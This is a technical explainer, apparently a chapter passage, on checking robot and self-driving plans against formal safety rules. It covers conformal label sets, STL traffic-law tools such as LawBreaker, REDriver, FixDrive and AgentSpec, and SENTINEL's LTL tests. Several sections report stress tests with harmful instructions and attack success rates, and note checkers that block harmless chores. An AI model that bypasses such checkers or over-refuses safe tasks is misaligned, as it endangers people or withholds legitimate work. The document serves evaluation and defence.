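In that test, Brunke and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of the objects. On the robot, the system chooses the closest name from a list of 200 categories, so it may label a tablet as a chopping board, and GPT-4o would then have no reason to keep water away from it. The researchers also tested only scenes in which nothing moved except the robot and what it was holding.

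### Sets of possible labels

Conformal prediction, the method used earlier to limit translation errors, can also limit labelling errors. Instead of one label, it gives a set that contains the true label with a chosen probability:

1. Collect n images with known labels.
2. Score each image as one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
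4. For a new image, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Then

P(the true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 images and α = 0.05, q is the 95th score. Suppose q is 0.9. A person is standing half hidden behind a tree, and the model gives "tree" a probability of 0.7, "person" 0.2 and "free space" 0.1. All three labels stay in the set, so the robot keeps the distance that the rules require for a person.

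The calibration can limit some kinds of mistakes more strictly than others. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a robot should switch to a fallback. This keeps the chance of accepting an action that would spill a bottle to at most α, but doesn't limit the number of needless fallbacks.

As with translation, the guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. It also covers only one image at a time. If the error rate is 5 per cent per image, the chance of at least one error over 20 images can again be much higher.

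### Covering a whole mission

One solution is to divide the permitted error among the checks. To keep the chance of any error over 20 checks to at most 5 per cent, each check can have an error rate of at most 0.25 per cent. This works even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

A lower error rate requires more data and produces larger sets. For an error rate of α, conformal prediction needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images to exclude any label, which is 19 images for 5 per cent and 399 for 0.25 per cent. With fewer, the set has to contain every possible label, and a cautious checker would allow almost nothing.

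*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off for a simulated robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the predicted set. Raising the coverage from 95 to 99 or 99.5 per cent made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck with no permitted action. At 95 per cent, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more missions than it did with a shield that used a single estimate.

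The shield also allows each action a small risk, up to λ. Even with perfect perception, the proven upper limit on the risk over n steps is therefore 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At the strictest setting tested, λ = 0.1, this limit reaches 96 per cent after 30 steps. The true risk may be far lower, but a limit this high guarantees little.

Another solution is to calibrate on whole journeys. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025) give each calibration environment a single score: the worst labelling error anywhere on the map, at any time and on any route. One error budget then covers the whole journey. They approximated "any route" with ten routes in each of 50 environments.

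The test used a simulated wheeled robot among trees, vehicles and a person, who was often near a tree. The robot had to stay at least 4 m from the person but only 0.5 m from a tree. The table covers 61 environments, and the two methods that use sets had a target of 95 per cent.

| Labels used for planning | True labels always included | Journeys completed safely | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
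| Most likely label | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Set based on the map's own probabilities | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Conformal set | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |

The map's own probabilities were badly calibrated. Sets built from them should have included all the true labels in 95 per cent of journeys, but did so in only 58 per cent. The conformal sets came close to the target, but their routes were about 50 per cent longer than those based on the most likely label. Most failures of the other two methods happened when an object was partly hidden, for example when the system labelled a person behind trees as a tree.

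When a set is too large for any safe route, the robot explores to gather more information. It could also ask a person. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this to a language-model planner. A robot asks for help if its set of possible actions still contains more than one after several attempts, and the guarantee covers the whole mission. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate a vision-language model's uncertainty without access to its internals, using similar examples with known answers. Their Fetch robot can then decide whether to act or first gather information by speaking or moving.

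### In a new building

All these methods depend on assumptions that may hold in the building where engineers tested the robot but not in the next one.

| Method | Assumption | How a new building can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown as a third value | The system recognises when it doesn't know | It confidently gives an unfamiliar object a familiar name |
| Safety margin | Position errors and people's speeds stay within known limits | Mirrors distort distances, or children run |
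| Probabilistic map | The sensor noise is known and landmarks stay put | The lighting differs, or people move the furniture |
| Conformal set | New scenes resemble the calibration scenes | Rooms, objects or lighting differ |

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested conformal sets after changing the number and positions of the trees and the time of day, from midday to dawn or dusk. The target was for the sets to include the true labels throughout 90 per cent of journeys, but the share fell from 90.2 to 80.3 per cent. The share of journeys completed safely fell less, from 96.7 to 93.4 per cent, because a wrong label matters only if it affects the route. A deliberately misleading scene could do more damage, because the calibration data contains nothing like it.

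Even in the same building, the robot's own behaviour can break the assumption that the calibration images represent what it will see in use. Scarbro and colleagues took their calibration images with the robot placed at random positions, but a robot with a shield visits some positions much more often than others. They therefore leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating a separate error rate for each true state. For example, the chance of missing a person who is standing in the doorway doesn't depend on how often the robot goes there. Because data is limited, the method uses a range for each rate and allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe for every rate in the range. This was practical for small models but not for the largest ones in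 the paper. The true rates may also fall outside these ranges in a new building.

Engineers can collect new calibration images in the building, but this won't reveal an object that the sensors never register. Sundarsingh and colleagues exclude such objects from their guarantee, because a map cell without any measurement looks like free space.

New images won't show what is in an opaque kettle either. The robot could record that it filled the kettle with water, and mark the contents as unknown whenever someone else may have used it.

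## Enforcing traffic rules in simulated driving

Traffic law is a convenient test for rule checkers because the rules already exist, many of them contain numbers, and a simulator can show whether a car obeys them. Between 2022 and 2025, a group based mainly at Singapore Management University wrote Chinese traffic laws as formulas, searched for situations in which a driving system broke them, and built several tools to make it comply.

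All these tests used Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo is a conventional system, with separate modules that perceive the road, plan a path and control the car. No language model chooses its actions, so the tests do not measure how well rules would restrain a language-model driver. The driving results in *ProbGuard* have the same limitation.

### Scoring how badly a car breaks a rule

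The propositions of signal temporal logic (STL) compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in speed ≤ 30. Its operators can also carry time limits. With time in minutes, the rule that the stove must go off within ten minutes becomes

G (stove-on → F[0,10] ¬stove-on).

Besides a verdict, STL gives each formula a score, called its robustness. A positive score means the car kept the rule and a negative one means it broke the rule. A program computes the score from the inside of the formula outwards:

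| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 30 | 30 minus the speed |
| not p | The score of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | The lower of the two scores |
| p or q | The higher of the two scores |
| always p | The lowest score of p at any moment |
| eventually p | The highest score of p at any moment |

To score "p until q", the program looks at each moment when q might come true and takes the lower of q's score at that moment and p's lowest score up to then. It uses the highest of these values as the final score.

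Article 46 of the Chinese regulations limits cars to 30 km/h in fog. Suppose a car drives at 28, 31 and 29 km/h at three successive moments, all in fog. The scores for speed ≤ 30 are 2, −1 and 1. "Always" takes the lowest, so the journey scores −1, which means the car exceeded the limit by 1 km/h at its worst moment. Driving at 31 km/h for an hour would give the same score.

The score is harder to interpret when a formula mixes different units. If the simulator measures fog on a scale from 0 to 1 and the law applies from 0.5, the full rule is

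G (fog ≥ 0.5 → speed ≤ 30).

"If p then q" means "not p, or q", so the program takes the higher of the two scores. With fog at 0.6 and the car at 31 km/h, "not foggy" scores −0.1 and the speed limit scores −1. The result is −0.1, because slightly thinner fog would have made the speed legal. The result would still be −0.1 at 90 km/h, so the score correctly indicates a violation in both cases but doesn't reflect how fast the car was going.

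### Writing traffic laws as formulas

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) identified 60 rules in the Chinese road traffic regulations that apply to an automated car. They wrote 57 of them as formulas, but the other three were too vague, including one that requires drivers to obey ferry staff.

The simulator could test only 24 of the rules. Its maps had no railway crossings or traffic lights with arrows, for example, and it could test none of the 12 highway rules. Another rule requires the car's doors to be shut, but Apollo had no sensor to detect this.

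The formulas describe the road from the driver's point of view. They refer to "the traffic light ahead" instead of a particular light on a particular map, so the same formula works at every junction. However, Sun and colleagues had to supply numbers that the law leaves out, such as how soon a car should move off. Some of their formulas also demand more than the law does. Article 38 says that vehicles are allowed to pass on a green light, provided that turning vehicles don't obstruct others. The corresponding formula is, in simplified form,

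G (green ∧ near-stop-line ∧ ¬others-have-priority → F[0,2] speed > 0.5).

This requires the car to be moving within two time steps, so a car that waits at a green light breaks the rule. The translation has turned a permission into an obligation. A similar error occurred in the pie rule, where "until" made it mandatory to freeze the fish.

LawBreaker then looks for ways to make Apollo break the formulas. A car can break the yellow-light rule by hesitating when it has already reached the stop line, or by driving through when it had room to stop. The program lists such possibilities separately, 82 in all for the testable laws, and searches for an example of each:

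1. It generates 20 random scenarios, with different traffic, pedestrians, weather and times of day.
2. It runs Apollo in each and scores how close the car came to each kind of violation.
3. It alters and combines the scenarios that came closest, and runs the new ones.
4. It repeats this for 20 generations.

Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 rules and the older Apollo 5.0 broke 12. Among other things, the car drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and crossed junctions on red after hesitating at a yellow light. The search also produced test cases that ended in accidents, 96 with Apollo 6.0 and 77 with Apollo 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning component that made the newer version drive more aggressively.

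The scores made the search only slightly better than random testing. On average, it found between one and five more kinds of violation per run, depending on the scenario and version.

These tests gave Apollo the true positions of obstacles in the simulator instead of making it recognise them. The later repair tools also assume accurate perception, so none of the results show what happens when the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

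### Correcting the planned path

To catch violations before they happen, *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) scores the path Apollo plans to drive over the next few seconds. If the score is below a chosen threshold, REDriver changes the path before it reaches the module that controls the car.

In their worked example, the car is 44 m from a stop line and the light is about to turn red. Apollo's plan puts the car 8.15 m before the line after six seconds and 0.75 m past it after eight, when the light will be red. The formula treats a car within 2 m of the line as having reached the junction. REDriver then works as follows:

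1. It scores the path up to each successive moment and finds the first moment at which the score is too low. With a threshold of 10, that is at six seconds, when the score is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15.
2. It calculates how much the score would rise if each quantity in the formula changed slightly. The distance to the stop line has one of the largest effects, at 0.5 per metre.
3. It divides the missing score by this effect: (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7.
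4. It moves the car's planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 m, which raises the score at that moment to 13.85.

The second step needs a score that changes smoothly, but taking the highest or lowest of several numbers can produce abrupt changes in slope. REDriver therefore replaces the highest value with

(1/a) ln(e^(ax₁) + … + e^(axₘ)),

which approaches the true maximum as a grows. It sets a to 10 and treats the minimum in the same way.

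Sun and colleagues prove that each correction raises this smoothed score, but not that it raises the score enough to satisfy the law. In the example, the car's position at eight seconds stays the same, so the repaired plan still takes it past the red light. The plan also requires the car to cover 16.6 m in two seconds, an average of 8.3 m/s, although its planned speed is about 5 m/s at the start of that interval and lower at the end. REDriver does not account for this link between position and speed. It relies on Apollo to make a new plan moments later, which it can correct again.

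REDriver was tested with the traffic-light law at three junctions where Apollo often broke it. The table shows how many of 100 runs obeyed the law.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Best result with REDriver | REDriver with a threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

The two large improvements came mostly from getting Apollo to drive through junctions where it had often failed to pass on green, which the formula counts as a violation. The results show that REDriver can make a car follow a complicated formula, but they provide much less evidence about whether it prevents dangerous driving. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes led Apollo to issue a stop command, which overrides the planned path, so REDriver's corrections had no effect.

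The best results also come from trying 13 thresholds on the same scenarios. A threshold that is too low leaves little time to react, but one that is too high causes needless corrections, because many legal paths score exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, REDriver changed 3.6 per cent of Apollo's plans with a threshold of 0.9 and 42.6 per cent with a threshold of 1.0. Checking took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and always less than 12, which is fast enough for driving.

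REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules that LawBreaker had found Apollo breaking. Sun and colleagues counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the runs, which would be a very low standard on a real road. They attribute the other seven failures to missing simulator support. Most of those rules concern signals and lights. For example, REDriver sent a command to switch on the fog lights, but the simulated car had none. The seven also include the 30 km/h limit in fog, although REDriver enforced that limit in a later test with a newer version of Apollo.

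### Changing how the car drives

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, introduced a language for rules that adjust the settings of Apollo's planner. Each rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional event that ends it. A rule for the fog limit could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Always |
| Condition | It is foggy |
| Action | Set the maximum speed to 30 km/h |
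| Ends when | The fog stops |

People can read such a rule more easily than a corrected path, and it still applies on later journeys. However, μDrive changes the planner's settings, usually within about a tenth of a second, and leaves the planner to produce a legal path. It doesn't check a formula while the car drives.

In ten scenarios, Apollo obeyed the law in at most 40 per cent of runs without μDrive and in every run with it. Some of these successes depended on commands a person gave during the journey. For instance, Apollo couldn't recognise a traffic jam at a junction, so someone had to tell the car to stop and later to start again. The results therefore show that people can control Apollo through μDrive, but not that rules written in advance would have been enough. The simulator still didn't support six laws, mostly about lights and signals, but the fog limit now worked.

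The formulas also missed violations in two of the ten scenarios. Apollo turned across other traffic without giving way and caused a collision, but the score was positive both times. LawBreaker's software could not check complicated rights of way, and Wang and colleagues found the violations only by inspecting the runs.

### Rules written after a violation

In *FixDrive*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write the μDrive rules. They considered language models too slow and unpredictable to make decisions while the car is moving, so FixDrive uses the model only after a journey has gone wrong.

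FixDrive first uses the robustness score to pick two moments from the recording: the violation and a near miss shortly before it, when the score first fell to a chosen threshold. With a speed limit of 60 km/h and a threshold of 5, a car that keeps accelerating has its near miss at 55 km/h. GPT-4 Turbo receives a picture of each moment, the weather, Apollo's settings and the law in plain language. The model then fills in a structured form, which ensures that the result is a valid μDrive rule, though not necessarily a useful one.

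Sun and colleagues generated 20 rules for each of eight scenarios and replayed the scenario with each rule. In the table, the figures for Apollo and REDriver are the shares of runs that obeyed the law, and the last column is the share of GPT-4 Turbo's rules that prevented the violation.

| Scenario | Apollo | REDriver | Rules that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on green without giving way | 0% | 0% | 30% |
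| Turns left at a stop sign without giving way | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters the junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters the junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaches a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

*FixDrive* reports a pass rate of 100 per cent in every scenario, but only for the generated rules that worked, which were about half on average. Each attempt to fix a violation costs eight cents. When 15 per cent of rules work, GPT-4 Turbo needs about seven attempts on average, which cost roughly 50 cents. This is still cheap, since a simulator can discard the failed rules before they reach a car.

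FixDrive solved some problems that REDriver couldn't. In the first scenario, Apollo wrongly predicted that another vehicle would stay out of its way, and REDriver relied on the same prediction. The successful FixDrive rules made the car keep larger distances from other vehicles throughout the journey, so it depended less on correct predictions.

When GPT-4 Turbo received only a written description of the two moments, without pictures, it failed to produce any working rule in three scenarios. The results also depended on the threshold used to choose the near miss. In the first scenario, a low threshold gave a picture in which the car was already blocking the other vehicle, and a high one gave a picture taken before the turn had begun. Only a threshold of 15 led to a working rule in all eight scenarios, and Sun and colleagues chose it using those same scenarios.

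A rule that prevents one violation could cause trouble elsewhere. To test for this, they applied all 22 generated rules to 269 ordinary scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from nine to eight. Other road users were at fault in the remaining accidents, typically for hitting the car from behind. The rules did no visible harm in these scenarios, but that isn't guaranteed in others.

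### AgentSpec on the road and in the kitchen

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) extended triggered rules to language-model agents in general, including household robots and programs that write code. Each rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. The event might be a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of a task. The response can stop the agent, ask a person, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a prescribed action. For example, before a household robot pours something, one rule stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant.

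The driving test used the eight scenarios from *FixDrive*, and the car obeyed the law in every run. The AgentSpec paper describes the rules as hand-written but also says they came from *FixDrive*. The one published example, which prevents collisions by keeping larger distances, has the same condition and the same five settings as a rule that GPT-4 Turbo had written for the first scenario. *FixDrive* had already shown that such rules worked in these scenarios, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The new result is that AgentSpec can express and apply them.

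Wang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's o1 model to write new rules without any examples of dangerous scenarios. Its six rules prevented five of the eight violations. They failed in both traffic-light scenarios because they specified the wrong response to the lights. They also failed to enforce the speed limit in fog because o1 had applied it only to the fast lane, so the car could still speed in the others. The rule for avoiding collisions counted as successful, but it stopped the car abruptly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, which might cause a rear-end collision in real traffic.

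The household test did involve a language-model planner. It covered 12 rules written by people and 250 dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as fire, electric shock and breakage.

| | Without AgentSpec | With AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions carried out, by category | 0% to 78.57% | 0% in every category |
| Safe instructions carried out | 58.62% | 54.26% |

The rules stopped all the dangerous actions and blocked few of the robot's safe tasks. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the dangerous instructions. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test's descriptions of its hazards, so the result shows how well fixed rules work when the people writing them know which hazards to expect. AgentSpec did much worse in the comparisons by other teams described earlier. Checking the rules takes about one millisecond per household action.

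OpenAI's o1 also wrote rules for the household test. It saw 25 of the dangerous instructions as examples, and Wang and colleagues tested its rules on the other 225. The rules stopped 95.56 per cent of the dangerous cases, which matches 215 out of 225. Wang and colleagues call this figure "precision", but it is normally called recall. Precision normally means the share of stopped cases that were really dangerous. They also report a "recall" of 70.96 per cent, but they don't use that word in its normal sense either.

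The other figure is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to dangers the rules missed, but they missed fewer than 5 per cent. It probably reflects needless stops, because Wang and colleagues used harmless versions of the instructions to calculate it. For example, one of o1's rules banned all pouring, which would also prevent the robot from watering a plant. On either likely reading, o1's rules were good at stopping dangers but also stopped many harmless actions.

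### Drivers that use language models

In some newer work, the driver is a language model or a related system. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) uses the British Highway Code to train a vision-language-action model for driving. The model first learns to imitate expert drivers. It then trains with a reward that rises when its actions obey the rules and falls when they differ from the expert's.

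The rules cover speed, following distance and priority between road users, and are written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. A separate vision-language model describes the scene, and a program combines this description with the state of the car to predict the result of each possible action. After this training, the driver obeyed the rules more often and predicted the expert's actions more accurately than after imitation alone.

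Here the rules shape what the driver learns but don't block its actions, so the driver would still need a checker. The training also depends on the vision-language model's perception. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the reward may teach the driver not to give way.

*SanDRA* (2025) checks the safety of a language-model driver's decisions using reachability analysis, which computes all the states a vehicle could reach in a given time. If none of the positions the car could reach overlap with those that other vehicles could reach, the car can't hit them during that time, provided the assumptions about their movements are right. Like a shield, this kind of check doesn't depend on why the language model made its choice.

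### When laws conflict

Suppose a car has broken down in a narrow lane with a solid line beside it. The car behind can get past only by crossing the line, which the law forbids. But *FixDrive* also includes a rule against standing still for too long before reaching the destination:

G (F[0,200] speed > 0.5 ∨ near-destination)

The car will break one rule or the other, so a checker that requires both has no plan to allow.

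The systems described so far have no good way to decide which rule matters more. When REDriver joins two laws with "and", it uses the lower of their two scores, so being one metre over a line can weigh as much as being 1 km/h over the limit. μDrive keeps the rule that is already active. If one rule has set the maximum speed to 40 km/h and fog then triggers another that would set it to 30, μDrive doesn't activate the fog rule. If both start to apply at the same moment, the language's definition allows either to be activated first. A command from the rider overrides both.

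A better approach is to rank the rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a planner that compares two paths first by how badly they break the most important rule, and considers the next rule only if they tie. The ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

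For the broken-down car, the ranking might put avoiding collisions first, not blocking the road second and staying behind the line third. Four possible plans would then compare as follows:

| Plan | Collision | Stands still too long | Time across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the car | No | Yes | 0 s |
| Pass now, despite oncoming traffic | Yes | No | 5 s |
| Wait for a gap, pass and return at once | No | No | 5 s |
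| Wait for a gap, pass and return later | No | No | 12 s |

The first rule eliminates the second plan, and the second rule eliminates the first. Both remaining plans cross the line, so the planner chooses the one that spends less time across it. If the second and third rules were swapped, the car would wait behind the obstacle indefinitely. The program can't determine the right order, so lawmakers or engineers have to set it.

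The 2013 method described earlier gives each formula a reward larger than those of all less important formulas combined. This matches a strict ranking when each rule is simply kept or broken. The two may differ when violations vary in size, because driving across the line for long enough could outweigh a minor collision, whereas a strict ranking always puts avoiding the collision first.

A planner that ranks rules strictly can choose a bad path if it compares raw robustness scores. A path that passes other cars at 3.01 m would always beat one that passes them at 3 m, no matter how many lower-ranked rules it broke. To avoid this, the planner should treat all paths that satisfy a rule as equally good on that rule, and compare scores only when the rule is broken.

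Some conflicts between rules come from translating the law into formulas rather than from the law itself. Suppose the light is green but the junction ahead is jammed. Chinese law requires the car to wait, while LawBreaker's green-light formula requires it to move within two time steps. Ranking the traffic-jam rule higher would make the car wait. However, the law permits a car to go on green but does not require it to, so correcting the formula would remove the conflict.

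## Testing a robot that has a checker

When a robot with a checker does something dangerous, the cause may be a wrong formula, a wrong proposition, a plan the checker should have refused, or a movement the plan didn't describe. An attack success rate for the whole robot doesn't show which of these caused the failure. It can also miss a fault, because a robot with a reversed oven rule passes any test in which the planner never leaves the oven on. Engineers therefore need to test each part separately and then together.

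| Test | Measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Share that mean the same as a correct reference | The oven rule forbids switching the oven off |
| Propositions | Missed and false detections, counted for each proposition | "Child nearby" is false while a child stands behind the sofa |
| Accepted plans | Dangerous plans accepted, safe plans refused | The checker accepts a plan that leaves the stove on |
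| Executed movements | Runs that break a rule, judged by the true state of the room | The arm carries a lit candle past a towel |
| Whole robot | Harmful instructions carried out, safe instructions completed safely | The robot refuses some chores because one harmful request came with them |

*SENTINEL*, by Zhan and colleagues, covers formulas, plans and movements. Its main results are for language-model planners that had the rules in their prompts but no checker, so the results show how often a checker would have to step in.

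### Comparing two formulas

To mark a translation, a tester needs a correct formula to compare it with. Zhan and colleagues labelled objects by hazard, such as "liquid" or "dangerous appliance", and had four specialists write rule templates for these labels. A program filled in the templates with the objects in each scene. Annotators translated the resulting rules into English, and the models had to translate them back into LTL.

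Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so a program compares the traces they allow:

1. It builds an automaton that accepts every trace that satisfies the reference but breaks the model's formula.
2. It builds another for traces that satisfy the model's formula but break the reference.
3. If neither automaton accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent.

Suppose the reference formula for the pie rule uses weak until and the model's formula uses until. The first automaton accepts the run in which the robot washes the dishes and touches neither the pie nor the fish, so the model's formula is too strict. If the second automaton accepted a run, the model's formula would be too lax, which is usually more dangerous. An equivalence score counts both errors the same way, so a safety test should report them separately.

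DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the nine models, getting 84.5 per cent of the formulas right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 71.4 per cent. The older GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3 per cent of the rules about order, but only 36.7 per cent of the rules that forbid a state. Models had the most trouble with conditional bans, such as keeping paper away from a stove while the stove is on, because they had to attach the condition to the right objects and propositions.

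The reference formula can be wrong too. One template requires an unplugged appliance to stay off until it is plugged in again, and the specialists wrote it with the ordinary until operator. Read literally, the formula also requires the robot to plug the appliance back in. This is the same mistake as in the pie rule, and a model that avoided it would lose marks.

Engineers can estimate how many real errors a review of the rules has missed by planting known errors beforehand. IEC (2000), a guide to safety techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission, calls this error seeding. Suppose an engineer plants 20 faulty formulas among the rules, and the reviewers find 15 of them and six real errors. If they also found 75% of the real errors, there were about eight, so about two remain. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

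### Testing the propositions

SENTINEL takes its propositions from the simulator, which stores the true state of every object. With a real robot, testers need a second record of the room that is more reliable than the robot's own. They could film the trial and label the video by hand, or put tracking markers on people and objects.

Testers can then run the same automaton on both the robot's record and the true one. If it allows an action on the robot's record but refuses it on the true one, a perception error has caused it to allow an action that breaks the rule. If it does the reverse, the error has stopped the robot needlessly. The comparison also catches errors with lasting effects, such as a single misread image of the hall that lifts the bathroom rule for the rest of the day.

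The test scenes should include cases where detectors are weakest, such as a child half hidden by furniture, and values on both sides of each threshold. For a rule that applies within 2 m of a person, for example, someone should stand 1.9 m from the robot in one test and 2.1 m away in another.

### Testing plans

Testers need a set of plans for which they already know whether the checker should accept or reject each one. If they let the planner write all the plans, a well-behaved planner may never propose the action that the checker would wrongly accept. They should feed prepared plans directly to the checker, including pairs that differ in one step, plans that end before an obligation is met, and pairs that together create a danger, such as the bleach and the coffee.

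In SENTINEL, each model wrote five plans for each of 91 long household tasks in VirtualHome. A plan was a series of intermediate states, such as "pan on stove". One program tested these states against the reference formulas, and another searched for actions that would lead from each state to the next.

Testers should also make sure that each task has a safe solution. In one of the paper's example prompts, the task is to cook some food, and the oven must be on in the final state. But a safety rule in the same prompt requires any oven that is on to be turned off later, so no plan that ends can satisfy both the task and the rule.

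### Testing movements

Zhan and colleagues then had the models act in AI2-THOR, where objects have positions and can collide. They ran each task five times because a model can choose different actions when given the same prompt. A program merged the runs into a tree that branches where the runs differ.

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a temporal logic for such trees. It adds "on every branch", written A, and "on some branch", written E, to the operators of LTL. The rule G ¬phone-wet becomes AG ¬phone-wet, "on every branch, the phone is never wet". Merging the runs into a tree saves time because the program evaluates the shared steps only once. Checking 100 runs took 0.82 seconds with the tree and 18 seconds without it. For rules like the ones in SENTINEL, merging doesn't reveal extra violations, because the tree passes exactly when every run in it passes.

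The program is also stricter than RoboGuard's algorithm at the end of a run. If a rule requires something in the next step and the run has no next step, the program counts the rule as broken.

Some of the dangers appeared only when the robot moved:

- **The candle.** A lit candle had to stay at least half a metre from anything flammable. In one run, the program that steered the robot took no account of this rule and carried the lit candle past a towel. In 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 had no run out of 100 that was both safe and successful.
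- **The wine bottle.** The plan was to pick up a bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. Both steps are harmless on paper, but the robot caused a collision when it opened the cabinet with the bottle in its hand. Opening the cabinet first might have put its door between the robot and the bottle.
- **The phone.** The robot placed a kettle of water on a stove, too close to a phone. It could have moved the phone first or used another stove.

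Zhan and colleagues tried to solve the candle problem with a simple filter that put out the candle whenever the robot saw something flammable nearby. The filter failed in most of the tasks because the robot often wasn't facing the flammable object, and because it didn't prevent other dangers, such as collisions with open doors. It would also stop the robot from completing a task in which the candle had to light a table.

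Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that these results come with no formal guarantee. To prove that a robot can't break a rule, a program would have to examine every state the robot could reach. A realistic home has too many states for that, and there is no practical way to describe everything a camera might show. No one has a usable model of how likely a language model is to produce each possible output, either. SENTINEL's results are therefore certain only for the runs it sampled. For example, if a planner starts a fire in one run out of ten, five independent runs will include no fire 59 per cent of the time.

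The simulator may also be wrong. Zhan and colleagues used a real arm to test two plans for heating food in a microwave that had an aluminium can inside. One plan removed the can first and the other didn't, and the verdicts matched those from the simulator. But the check covered only the plans, so the match is little evidence that the simulator predicts real movements. Testers would need to repeat many of the simulated runs on the robot and compare the results.

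### Why the SENTINEL scores don't form a series

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas correct | 71.4% | 76.4% | VirtualHome rules |
| Plans safe | 89.9% | 91.9% | 91 long VirtualHome tasks |
| Plans safe and successful | 86.9% | 87.7% | The same |
| Runs safe | 67.3% | 55.0% | 120 short and 91 long AI2-THOR tasks |
| Runs safe and successful | 51.7% | 41.2% | The same |

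The plans and the runs in the table come from different tasks in different simulators, although both sets happen to contain 91 long tasks. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of GPT-5.5's safe plans became dangerous when the robot carried them out.

Including short tasks also raises the scores for runs. GPT-5 was safe in 86.4 per cent of runs on short tasks but only 10.3 per cent on long ones. A version that received a camera image after every step was safe in 41.4 per cent of runs on long tasks. If the runs had covered only long tasks, as the plans did, the gap between the two scores would probably have been wider.

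A fair comparison would check the plan and the run for the same task. Testers could then count the runs that broke a rule even though the plan had passed, which are the violations that no plan checker can prevent.

### Testing the whole robot

A robot that does nothing breaks hardly any rules. On SENTINEL's long tasks, a robot that used Gemma-3-27B, a small open model, was safe in 87.6 per cent of runs, more than twice as often as one that used GPT-5 with images. But it completed only 4.8 per cent of the tasks, and 1.8 per cent of its runs were both safe and successful.

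A test of the whole robot therefore needs safe instructions as well as harmful ones, preferably in matched pairs. "Bring the knife to the cook" and "bring the knife to the toddler" show whether the checker responds to the danger or just to the word "knife". The test also needs mixed instructions like those used for RuleGraph. Testers should report how many safe tasks the robot completed without breaking a rule, how many it abandoned, and how long the checks took.

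Testers should run each trial with and without the checker, because otherwise the checker could score well just because the planner was careful. When a run fails, they can replace one part of the system with a perfect version and repeat the run. If the danger disappears with hand-written formulas, the translation caused the failure. If it disappears only when the checker receives the true propositions, perception caused it.

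The fallbacks need tests of their own. Testers could cut the network connection while the stove is on, or make the checker refuse every action while the arm is holding a hot pan.

### What a small trial can show

Suppose a robot fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

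p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large n, 3/n is a good approximation. With 35 runs, one failure would raise the limit from 8.2 to about 13 per cent.

AgentSpec's perfect score in eight driving scenarios falls in the first row, and RoboGuard's perfect score on 35 real-robot prompts falls in the second. Both limits are too optimistic, because neither set of runs was independent. RoboGuard's prompts were five wordings of each of seven behaviours. If the five wordings always succeeded or failed together, there would be only seven independent trials, and the limit would rise to 35 per cent. AgentSpec's scenarios were also not a random sample, because similar rules had already worked in them.

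### Why attackers break the calculation

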